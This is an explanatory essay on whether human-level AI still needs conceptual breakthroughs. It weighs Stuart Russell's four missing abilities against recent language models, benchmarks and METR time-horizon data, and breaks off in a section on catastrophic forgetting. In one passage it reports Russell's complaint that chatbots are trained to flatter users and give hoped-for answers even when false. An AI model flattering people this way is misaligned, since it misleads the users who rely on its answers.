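# Conceptual breakthroughs still needed for human-level AI, and whether one discovery could cause a sudden jump

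## What do "human-level AI" and "conceptual breakthrough" mean?

Human-level AI is a hypothetical machine that could quickly learn to do well at any task humans can do well. Most companies and many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Much of the argument over how soon it might come is about two claims. One is that several basic ideas are still missing, and that more data and computing power will not make up for them. The other is that a single new idea could make machines more capable very suddenly.

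Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks human-level AI still requires new ideas and warns that one could arrive without notice. In September 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting useful energy from atoms. About a day later, another physicist, Leo Szilard, conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

### Three definitions, three sets of gaps

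Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean a system that can quickly learn to perform to a high standard in "any task environment" where people, alone or in groups, do well. A machine built with a thousand skills but unable to learn more would not meet this definition. Neither would a machine without a usable body, because "any task environment" includes physical work, such as Russell's examples of building bridges and cooking dinner for a hundred guests.

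Russell's definition sets a very high bar because it includes groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets human level at roughly the median individual and reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts. Here, "human-level AI" means Russell's definition without the groups.

A looser standard is the ability to do most paid work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase "most economically valuable work" to OpenAI's charter. They note that the phrase doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". Counting only work done at a computer loosens the standard further, because it no longer requires robotics.

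The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a much stricter definition. To meet it, a system on the market must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

Suppose a system knows accountancy, law and programming about as well as an ordinary employee, but forgets each client when the job ends and cannot do physical work. It may meet the computer-work definition. It falls short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because its work isn't good enough, and it may also cost too much, though that definition doesn't require it to learn a new trade. It falls short of Russell's because it doesn't learn quickly and has no body. Two researchers who agree on all the facts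 about this system could therefore still disagree about whether any ideas are missing, because they use different definitions.

Definitions in actual use also differ in which systems they would count as human-level. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That definition includes robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI, so it could be harder to meet than one about remote office jobs. But it does not require pursuing long projects or having new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

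As Russell argues, there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence", because abilities differ so much from one kind of thinking to another. By the time a system is general, it will almost certainly be far ahead of people in many areas.

### How the current systems work

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers then normally freeze the weights, so the system's conversations with users don't change them.

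Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. More weights and more data both require more compute, so it is a convenient measure of scale.

The transformer is a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network calculates which other tokens are relevant to each token and mixes in information from them. Because it compares tokens pair by pair, the computation needed for this step grows with the square of the text's length. A large language model is usually a transformer trained to predict the next token across a vast body of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

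Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it example answers to copy. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Formally, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. "Discounted" means that a reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

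A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out intermediate steps, and developers reward the attempts that end in a correct answer, so steps that tend to help become more frequent. After training, a user can often get a better answer by letting the model work longer, which researchers call test-time scaling. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to use more compute than the original text-prediction stage.

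### More scale, a better method, or a new concept

Scaling means giving the same kind of method more data, weights or compute, while refinement means changing the method so that it performs better with the same resources. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They attribute such gains largely to many small changes that add up, and much less to rare inventions like the transformer.

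A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that supplies an ability the old method would not reach at any feasible scale. Deciding whether an idea qualifies means estimating what the old method would have done with all the resources anyone could have given it, which nobody observed. Let C_old be the compute the old method would need for the ability, C_new the compute the new method needs, and C_max the most compute anyone could feasibly use.

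- If C_old ≤ C_max, the new idea is a refinement, however much money it saves.
- If C_new ≤ C_max < C_old, it is a breakthrough.

The comparison assumes that the old method also gets as much data as anyone could feasibly collect or generate. If no amount of compute would be enough for the old method, C_old is infinite and the new method clearly counts as a conceptual breakthrough.

C_max rises over time. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to figures in *From AGI to ASI*. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about a million. An ability out of reach for the old method in 2026 might be within its reach in 2036, so any claim that an ability requires a breakthrough has to specify a date.

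C_old is even harder to pin down, and people routinely skip this step. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the announcement had no control, since crediting the new model with a new ability requires showing that older models could not do the same. A mathematician then reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. The objection holds even though he knew that an answer existed, which helps a good deal.

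Whether an advance counts as a conceptual breakthrough depends on which older method it is compared with. The board game Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, by Russell's figure. A machine checking a billion billion positions a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10³⁶, so no budget would make it possible to examine them all. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion Ke Jie in 2017, used neural networks to estimate how promising a position was and searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Compared with exhaustive search, this learned evaluation is a breakthrough on any reading of the test. It is harder to argue that it was a breakthrough over the programs just before AlphaGo, which sampled random continuations and already played good amateur Go.

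It is disputed whether reasoning models count as a conceptual breakthrough. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so a model that must answer at once can fail on a problem that needs a long chain of dependent steps. Writing out the intermediate steps removes that limit. Genewein and colleagues accept that test-time scaling can, to some degree, extend capabilities independently of a model's size, which seems to support calling reasoning models a breakthrough.

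But earlier language models could also write out steps if a user asked them to, and reinforcement learning is decades old. Scaling alone was also improving results. About five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the company's best model easily handled that test and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The test's C_old is how far that improvement would have continued without reinforcement learning. A convincing estimate would need a model trained only on text prediction and instructions, with as much total compute as a current reasoning model and the same freedom to write out its working.

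Without that experiment, "refinement with a very large effect" seems the safer label, because every ingredient already existed and the training made an existing behavior reliable. Someone who thinks the old curve was about to flatten will disagree, and could be right.

Russell names decision-making over long timescales among the areas that need conceptual breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues also see "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe falls short of human level, and they list robust decision-making among the missing ingredients. But they class it among "evolutions" of the present paradigm because a large community is already working on it with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures or training procedures. Their scheme sorts ideas by how novel they are and how many people are pursuing them, not by whether the old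 method would have achieved the same result without them. From the same list of gaps, someone could therefore count no missing breakthroughs by their scheme and three or more by Russell's.

### Number and abruptness are separate questions

Progress could be slow and gradual even if only one idea is missing, or explosive even if many are. Each cell of this table describes one possible future.

| | Capability rises gradually | Capability jumps |
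|---|---|---|
| **At most one idea is missing** | Someone finds a way for models to keep learning after training. The first versions work badly, and laboratories spend ten years improving them. | The same idea works at the first serious attempt. Its discoverers run it in data centres that already exist, and reach human level within weeks. |
| **Several ideas are missing** | Four ideas arrive over thirty years. Each adds an ability of its own, and no single year stands out. | Three of the four ideas arrive and change little, because each is of limited use without the others. The fourth completes the set. |

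The upper right cell depends on what researchers call a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that a better algorithm could use immediately. In the lower right cell, a long list of missing ideas is little reassurance, because researchers could work through it for years with little visible effect. An unpredictable discovery also doesn't necessarily have a sudden effect, since the idea may still need a decade of engineering.

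Whether progress looks abrupt depends partly on how it is measured. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate per step improves from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%. Sarma and colleagues describe research that found a similar effect in language models, where abilities that seemed to appear suddenly under all-or-nothing scoring improved smoothly under finer scoring. Calling an advance a discontinuity therefore requires a stated measure and a baseline. Here the term means a single advance worth many years of progress on that measure at the earlier rate.

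### The strongest systems in autumn 2026

FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how fast the baseline has moved. It consists of original problems by professional mathematicians, and its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems after a revision. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may reason at length and run Python code, and must then submit a short program that returns the answer. The test grades only the answer, not a proof.

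Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on the original version of the benchmark, where some problems can take experts weeks. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it, which is a concern. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it did not, which is some reassurance for that model. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

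By 12 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). A harder test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), uses 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results on open problems from an internal model, some with Lean proofs. Mint puts them at several hundred and credits the same model with solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A list of successes doesn't give a success rate, so these results can't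 be compared directly with Astra's 3%. Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well, because answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues, who cite several of the new proofs, still find clear practical limitations in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

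## Which breakthroughs did Stuart Russell say were missing, and have they come?

Russell drew up his list of missing ideas in 2019, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. In *TI pioneer*, an interview for the Estonian science site ERR Novaator, he recalls that GPT-2 could write a sensible paragraph, but nobody then expected it to be true. He could not have tailored the list to the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a fair test of it.

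In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) names four abilities that machines lacked: understanding language with common sense, learning concepts and theories cumulatively, discovering useful actions, and managing their own thinking. He gives the same four in an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he lists only the first three.

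### The argument

Put together, the three texts make roughly this case:

1. A human-level system must learn quickly to do well at any task people do well.
2. To manage that, it needs at least the four abilities above.
3. Nobody knows how to build a machine that has them. If the leading experts formed one team with unlimited resources and combined all their best ideas, their system would still break in the real world.
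4. More engineers, more data and bigger computers will not supply the abilities. A faster machine running the wrong method just gives the wrong answer sooner.
5. New ideas arrive unpredictably, as Szilard's did.

*Conclusion:* human-level AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can say when it will come.

Russell was fairly confident that people had some time to prepare, because he thought several breakthroughs were still missing. If only one were missing, he writes, superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly, and people would probably be unprepared. He also thought his list was nearly complete, though solving the four problems might reveal a few more.

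Premise 3 was plainly right in 2019, and the dispute has since been mostly about premise 4. The Next Web's 2020 review *Human Compatible* quotes Russell's view that AI lacks the right software, not the hardware, and that even a computer as big as the universe wouldn't make up for this. On that view, C_old, the compute the existing method would need, is infinite.

As evidence for this, Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that a language system processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, yet its understanding was brittle and often parrot-like. If that much text didn't produce understanding, there is little reason to expect that more text will.

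The comparison shows that these systems learn far less from each word than a child does, but an inefficient method could still succeed with a feasible amount of text and compute. The method was also far from its limit when Russell wrote. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, those of 2026 use about four thousand times the compute of those of 2020. A child also learns language by seeing, touching and talking, so counting words understates how much information the child receives.

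Needing so many examples is still a serious objection to calling such a system human-level, since Russell's definition requires it to learn *quickly*. A new trade or a rare disease may have only a handful of examples. So his evidence is weak on whether machines could come to understand language, but much stronger on whether they could learn something new.

### Understanding language with common sense

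Understanding a text here means being able to answer questions about it, even when the answers depend on things the writer left out. The system should choose the answer *a* that maximizes P(*a* | q, T, K), where q is the question, T is the text and K is background knowledge. A system that has only T will often fail.

Russell's example comes from a test for nine-year-olds, which asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race that some children are planning. A machine has to work out that the children will wear the skates, that the skates are not racing one another, and that "surface" means what the children skate on, not what the spectators sit on. The answer also depends on the planners' aims, and might well be different if they were sadistic army trainers.

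Russell thought the difficulty was circular, because reading takes knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, was meant to get around this by using the facts it had collected to help it read more. It read English web pages from 2010 to 2018 and gathered over 120 million "beliefs", but assigned high confidence to only 3% of them. Misreadings produced false beliefs, such as that Nepal is also called the United States, and those beliefs caused more misreadings, so people had to keep removing them.

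Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would solve this problem. He suggested giving the program a lot of hand-entered knowledge at the start, and richer ways to represent causes, beliefs and uncertainty.

Language models got out of the circle without either of these. NELL learned from its own conclusions, so its errors compounded. The first stage of a language model's training always compares the model's guess with the next word that a person actually wrote, so a wrong guess leads to a correction. A network can also predict text about skating more easily if its weights somehow encode that skates have small wheels, so training pushes the weights that way without anyone having to write the fact down.

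Current models routinely handle questions like the roller-skate one, and Russell accepts that much has changed. Sinha's *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, an Indian Express interview with Russell, reports his view that GPT-4 could reason about things that clearly were not in its training data. He had predicted this kind of progress in 2020, when he told Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, a think tank, that researchers would "figure out language" in the 2020s, though not perfectly.

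His book also contains a much harder test, which is to read every document available at the end of 1973 and assess the probable outcome of the impeachment process against President Nixon. A current model can't take this test fairly, because its training data include the answer. A fair test would need either a model trained on nothing later than 1973 or a case that is still undecided.

Russell still complains that chatbots flatter users instead of telling them the truth. According to ERR Novaator, he blames this on developers training chatbots to please users, so that they give the answer a person hopes for even when it is false. This is a real fault, but it comes from what developers reward, and a system could understand a question well and still flatter the person who asked it.

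### Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

Let K_t be what a system knows at time *t*, and D_t the data that reach it then. Learning is cumulative if

K_{t+1} = L(K_t, D_t),

where L is the learning method. The system interprets new data using what it already knows, and keeps the result for next time. There are two things to check. As K grows, a new concept should take fewer examples to learn. And L has to be able to add terms that were nowhere in the data, as physicists once added "electron".

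Russell's example is the first detection of gravitational waves. Two black holes merged about 1.4 billion years ago, and on 14 September 2015 the waves reached the LIGO detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, stretching space by about one part in 2.5 × 10²¹. Physicists recognized the signal because they had already used general relativity to calculate its exact shape. That calculation relied on concepts developed over centuries, including mass, force, electric fields and lasers, which each generation learned from books rather than by repeating the previous generation's experiments.

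Russell says purely data-driven learning can't do all this, though one could in principle describe the task as a single enormous mapping, with everything anyone has ever sensed as the input and "two black holes merged" as the output.

Prior knowledge also determines which variables to consider. A model of LIGO's signal includes the masses of the black holes and leaves out the baseball schedule, while a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge does the reverse. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this sort of knowledge an *overhypothesis*. It identifies which kinds of prediction are worth considering but doesn't itself predict the traffic. In 2019, people usually chose the relevant variables for the machine.

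Inventing concepts is harder. Russell imagines a robot watching backgammon and seeing that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two, but only after a roll such as 2-2 or 5-5. If the robot can add the concept "doubles", its theory of the game gets much shorter. Programs could already do this in simple cases, but in a rich theory the number of possible new concepts becomes enormous.

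Training on the written record has given language models humanity's accumulated knowledge all at once. A model can start from general relativity, as a physics student does, and the recent proofs of open conjectures show that systems can build on concepts mathematicians have written down. But the number of proofs doesn't measure whether a system can produce a concept comparable to mass or charge, on which later work depends. Developers also normally freeze the weights, so what a system works out in one job is lost to the next unless somebody, or the system itself, records it.

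Russell still says that AI needs far more examples than people do. He told Woodson that a child learns "giraffe" from one picture, and that no shop sells a picture book with 2 million giraffes. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), an unsigned summary of a podcast, he now says that AI may need four or five billion examples where a person needs four or five. This comparison is fair for a network that starts with no knowledge. But a trained model can often use a made-up word correctly after one definition in the prompt, so the number of examples needed falls as knowledge grows. The model doesn't retain what it learns this way after the conversation ends.

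### Discovering useful abstract actions

Russell told getAbstract that planning over long timescales was the most important of the four breakthroughs. AlphaGo can look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor-control decisions. People cope by thinking at many levels at once, from small movements of the steering wheel to the whole drive, a week's project, and a career.

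Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave this a standard mathematical form in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An *option* is an action that lasts for many steps, and it has three parts:

- **I**, the set of situations in which the option can start;
- **π**, a policy, which gives the action to take in each situation while the option runs;
- **β(s)**, the probability that the option ends in situation *s*.

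"Drive to work" can start when the driver is in a working car with the key. Its policy uses smaller options, such as "stay in this lane" and "turn left at the lights". It ends when the car is parked at work, or perhaps if the road is closed. "Stay in this lane" can start on any marked road, its policy constantly makes tiny steering corrections, and it ends at the junction.

Options make planning vastly cheaper. Suppose a task has 12 steps, with 10 choices at each. A planner that considers every sequence has 10¹² plans to evaluate. Now suppose the task splits into 4 independent stages of 3 steps each, and the planner can choose from 10 subgoals at each stage. It first compares 10⁴ outline plans. Then it fills in only the best outline, which means 10³ sequences for each of the 4 stages. The total is

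10⁴ + 4 × 10³ = 14,000 evaluations,

or about 70 million times fewer. The saving depends on being able to judge an outline without working out its details, and on the stages really being independent. If the way the driver parks on Monday determines whether the car starts on Tuesday, some of the saving disappears.

The planner in this example had its subgoals from the start. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that good algorithms already existed for planning with a hierarchy of actions that people supply, and that the main missing piece was a way for a machine to construct the hierarchy itself. He pictures a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. It's easy to train the robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but this relies on the trainer already knowing what standing up is. Russell wants the robot to discover for itself that standing up is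 useful because many other plans begin with it.

He called this the most important step still needed for human-level AI. He also thought it could come at any moment, perhaps from someone putting existing ideas together in the right way. He mentioned a 2018 DeepMind paper on the video game *Quake III* that claimed its system represented behavior at more than one timescale. Russell said he wasn't completely sure what the claim meant, but he thought it sounded like progress.

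Language models avoid part of the problem. As Russell observes, people pass on their library of actions through language, and "apply for a visa" is a single step in a plan because there are words for it. A model trained on text learns these actions along with the words. It can write an outline in ordinary phrases, then turn each phrase into commands. Agents, which are models that act through software as well as producing text, do this when they send email or carry out transactions on a website. In his interview with Sinha, Russell counts GPT-4 as one major step since ChatGPT and agents as half a step.

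But that is using a library of actions, and Russell said the missing breakthrough was building one. Words are little help to a model in planning actions nobody has named, or most of the hand movements needed to tie a knot.

### How long a task can current systems finish?

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people do the tasks first, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

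p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the system's chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

| System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
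| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowers the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last figure is from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), where METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best systems now fail too few of the long ones.

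A system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, so people can't rely on its results. The system itself may take much less time. If the risk of failure were the same for each hour's worth of work, it would complete a 40-hour project about 18% of the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have a clear way to score the result, unlike most people's work.

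Even so, going from minutes to many hours in three years is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaled-up language models can't plan over long periods. It is much weaker evidence that they can discover actions for themselves. Programmers have written at enormous length about how to break programming work into steps, so a library of actions borrowed from people should help most on METR's tasks.

### Managing one's own thinking

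Russell worked on the theory of this problem long before it was fashionable, in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), with Eric Wefald. A computation is worth doing if it is likely to improve the decision by more than the time costs. For a computation *c*,

value of *c* = E[value of the best action after *c*] − value of the best action now − cost of the time *c* takes,

where E is the average over the results *c* might have. An ideal thinker always does the most valuable computation next, and acts as soon as none has a positive value.

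Suppose a chess player thinks move A gives her a 60% chance of winning and move B gives her 50%. She could spend a minute studying B. There's a one-in-four chance she will find that B wins 80% of the time, and otherwise she will find that it wins only 40%. If she finds that B wins 80%, she switches to it and gains 20 points, so on average the minute gains her 5 points. If using up the minute lowers her chance of winning by 1 point, she still gains 4 points on average and should study B. If she's so short of time that it lowers her chance by 6 points, she should play A now. And if nothing she could learn about B would make it better than A, studying it has no value.

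As Russell describes it, AlphaGo performs millions or billions of small computations for each move, choosing the ones it estimates will improve its decision. All of them extend a line of play and evaluate the position at the end. Lee Sedol, the former world champion it beat in 2016, probably did no more than a few thousand computations per move, but they were of many different kinds. He could divide the board into separate fights, set himself the goal of keeping a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves because they ignored a threat. In 2019 nobody knew how to make a machine organize such varied computations.

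Reasoning models now produce many types of reasoning step. In a single stretch of text, a model may try a method, check a special case, notice a mistake and start again. This is closer to how Lee Sedol plays Go than to how AlphaGo does, and no programmer specified the types of step in advance. Russell describes the change approvingly in his ERR Novaator interview. He says some questions are too hard to answer in half a millisecond, just as some chess moves need thought and others do not.

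As for how long to think, a reasoning model doesn't usually calculate the value of its next step. At every point it assigns some probability to ending its reasoning and giving an answer, and training has shaped that probability. If developers reward only correct answers, extra thinking costs the model nothing until it reaches the limit on length. They can instead subtract a small amount for every token:

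reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

A model that maximized this reward perfectly would stop when the expected improvement from further thinking no longer justified the extra tokens. This is Russell and Wefald's rule, except that the model learns when to stop instead of calculating it. Because it learns this from the training problems, it may judge poorly on a new type of problem, especially one that has no answer. Many services also let the user choose an effort level or set a cap, so a person makes part of the decision.

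### The forecast of a return to logic and probability

In *If We Succeed*, Russell also predicted that over the coming decade AI would probably move away from "end-to-end" deep learning, in which one network learns the whole process from input to output. It would return toward modular systems, whose parts have well-defined meanings and are based on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would still be crucial for connecting these systems to raw data from cameras and other sensors. He acknowledged that many in the field disagreed.

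Russell's example of what the modular approach can do was probabilistic programming languages. A person uses one to describe how some part of the world works, including the uncertainties, and a general-purpose algorithm does the inference. The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty began as such a model, which took a few minutes to write. Russell said in his getAbstract interview that these languages could be the next big wave, perhaps combined with deep learning.

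So far the forecast is wrong. The next wave was language models, and the leading general systems of 2026 depend on large trained networks even more than those of 2022 did. Russell has acknowledged this, complaining to ERR Novaator that researchers had found something that more or less works and were rushing ahead with that one idea. The decade in his forecast ends around 2032, so he could still be right.

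Russell deserves some credit, since current systems do use formal tools. Models run Python to check calculations, and some write proofs in Lean. But he expected logic and probability to do the reasoning and networks to handle perception. In these systems, the network does most of the reasoning and uses a formal tool when it needs one.

Some of his reasons for the forecast have held up better than others. One was that flagship projects such as self-driving cars might fail and discredit deep learning, but investment grew instead. Another was the great benefit of being able to improve a system by giving it knowledge instead of more training data. Language models now allow a version of this, since a user can paste a manual into the prompt. Two other reasons still apply: learning from a few examples requires good prior knowledge, and people can inspect a modular system far more easily than a large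 set of weights.

### What Russell still calls missing

In February 2026 Russell appeared on *AI Futures*, a podcast by the venture capitalist Anirudh Suri. Hindustan Times published Suri's edited version of the conversation as *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. Russell praises the flexibility of language models as unprecedented in the history of AI, but he still thinks human-level AI is several major breakthroughs away. He says he never accepted that scaling up language models would produce "real intelligence". According to the summary by Stellar Moments, he also rejects the newer claim that scaling up reasoning models will be enough.

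Russell's complaint is now less about the four abilities than about the kind of system they have to run on. In Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he says the field is "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits when it should be developing programs, which are more expressive.

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of connected elements, and a neural network is a circuit whose connections can be adjusted. A program can repeat a step as often as the input requires, so a few lines of code can add two numbers of any length, while a circuit needs more parts to add longer numbers. Someone who learns the short rule can therefore apply it to cases unlike any they have seen, and may need only a few examples to find it. Russell told ERR Novaator that before computers, people wired up circuits to do calculations, and that they gave this up as soon as they could write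 programs.

Researchers train circuits rather than programs because programs are brittle, Russell explains in the same interview. A small change to a network's weights changes its behavior slightly, so training can improve it gradually, whereas a small change to a program usually breaks it. Russell wants programming languages robust enough for code to improve smoothly, and thinks researchers working in the current paradigm aren't looking for them.

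The objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. A model can now exceed its fixed amount of calculation by writing out its working, and it can write and run programs. But it is a circuit that learned to do these things from an immense amount of data, and Russell's point about the number of examples still holds.

Russell also told Sinha that there was about a 75% chance that the current push for human-level AI would fail because of technical limitations. If it does, he expects a "mini ice age" in AI research lasting about a decade. That leaves about a 25% chance of success, which is high for a method he calls fundamentally mistaken, although someone might supply a missing idea along the way.

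Russell also argues that the industry is in a bubble because present technology can't earn an adequate return on some $3 trillion of investment. He may be right, but a system could become extremely capable and still lose its investors money. According to the Hindustan Times report of his warning, he also argues that the industry has hit a wall of diminishing returns. Returns per dollar may well be falling, but capability on METR's tasks was rising faster than before.

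A list of missing ideas could keep changing whenever machines achieve part of it, and then no evidence would count against it. This criticism applies less to Russell than to many sceptics, because he said in 2019 that more gaps might appear, and in 2020 that language would probably come next. But he hasn't said what a language model would have to do to change his mind about scaling.

### Did new ideas or scale bring the progress?

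Progress on language came mostly from scale, and the best evidence is Russell's own account. He told ERR Novaator that the foundations of today's language models were all in the 2020 edition of his textbook, which he and Peter Norvig put together in 2019. A new edition would have to say that the models and their training data had grown, and cover post-training and reasoning, but he doesn't think it would need much updating. The method that made language models work was already available when he called language an unsolved problem, so by the test in the previous section, no conceptual breakthrough was necessary. The later training that teaches a model to answer helpfully was a valuable refinement.

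Of the breakthroughs Russell said were missing, managing thought is the one where progress most plausibly came from a new idea. Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning changed what developers rewarded, and models began to reason longer where it helped. This gave developers a new way to use compute, but the underlying techniques were old, and the gains also depended on language models that could already find a correct answer some of the time.

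Scale also gave models the human library of abstract actions, and training on multi-step tasks made them much better at combining those actions. Neither has clearly produced a machine that builds its own library from scratch, as Russell's robot would have to. That matters less than it did, since the human library may be nearly enough for office work, though it probably isn't for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

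Progress in cumulative learning has come almost entirely from scale, and it is the least complete of the four items on Russell's list. Models have absorbed the concepts that people wrote down, and they use them well enough to settle some open problems in mathematics. They don't yet reliably retain what they learn while working, and there's little evidence that they can invent concepts that a whole science then builds on. Russell's case that an idea is missing has weakened less here since 2019 than it has for the other three items.

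## Is learning from experience after training a missing idea?

Continual learning is much of what is still missing from Russell's cumulative learning. A system that learns continually would keep learning from new experience while in use, and retain what it learned without losing earlier skills. People do this in every job. Suppose a company that makes refrigerators for shops hires someone to handle warranty claims. At about 20 claims a day, she has seen some 2,500 after six months. By then she knows the forms, the customers, which installers to trust, which photographs show a dirty condenser rather than a broken compressor, and when a phone call will save a week of emails. Nobody taught her most of this, and she would struggle to write it all down.

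A language model that handled the same claims would retain none of this, because its weights stay frozen. It could use only what is in its context window (the text it can process at one time), including any old files that software fetches for it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

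Developers freeze the weights partly because further training often goes wrong. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that new data tend to affect a trained network too much or too little. To add a lot of new data, developers therefore usually discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Freezing also lets a developer test one model and sell it to everybody. If every customer's copy kept changing, pre-release tests would soon be a poor guide to its behavior.

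### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new one. Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains only on task B. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on B, without measuring the error on A. Task A depends on some of those weights, so performance on A collapses.

The network usually has room for both tasks. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* notes that networks that forget A when they learn B afterwards can typically do both well if trained on the two together. This is why replay works. It stores examples of A and mixes them into the training on B. But the store has to grow with the number of tasks, and a company using somebody else's model normally doesn't have the original training data to replay.

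Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried to protect the old skill without the old data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network on B while minimizing

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

- **θ** is the full set of weights, and **θᵢ** is weight number *i*.
- **L_B(θ)** is the error on task B.
- **θ*_A,ᵢ** is the value weight *i* had when training on A finished.
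- **Fᵢ** measures how much A depends on weight *i*. It is an entry in what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix, and it approximates how sharply the error on A rises as the weight moves.
- **λ** sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

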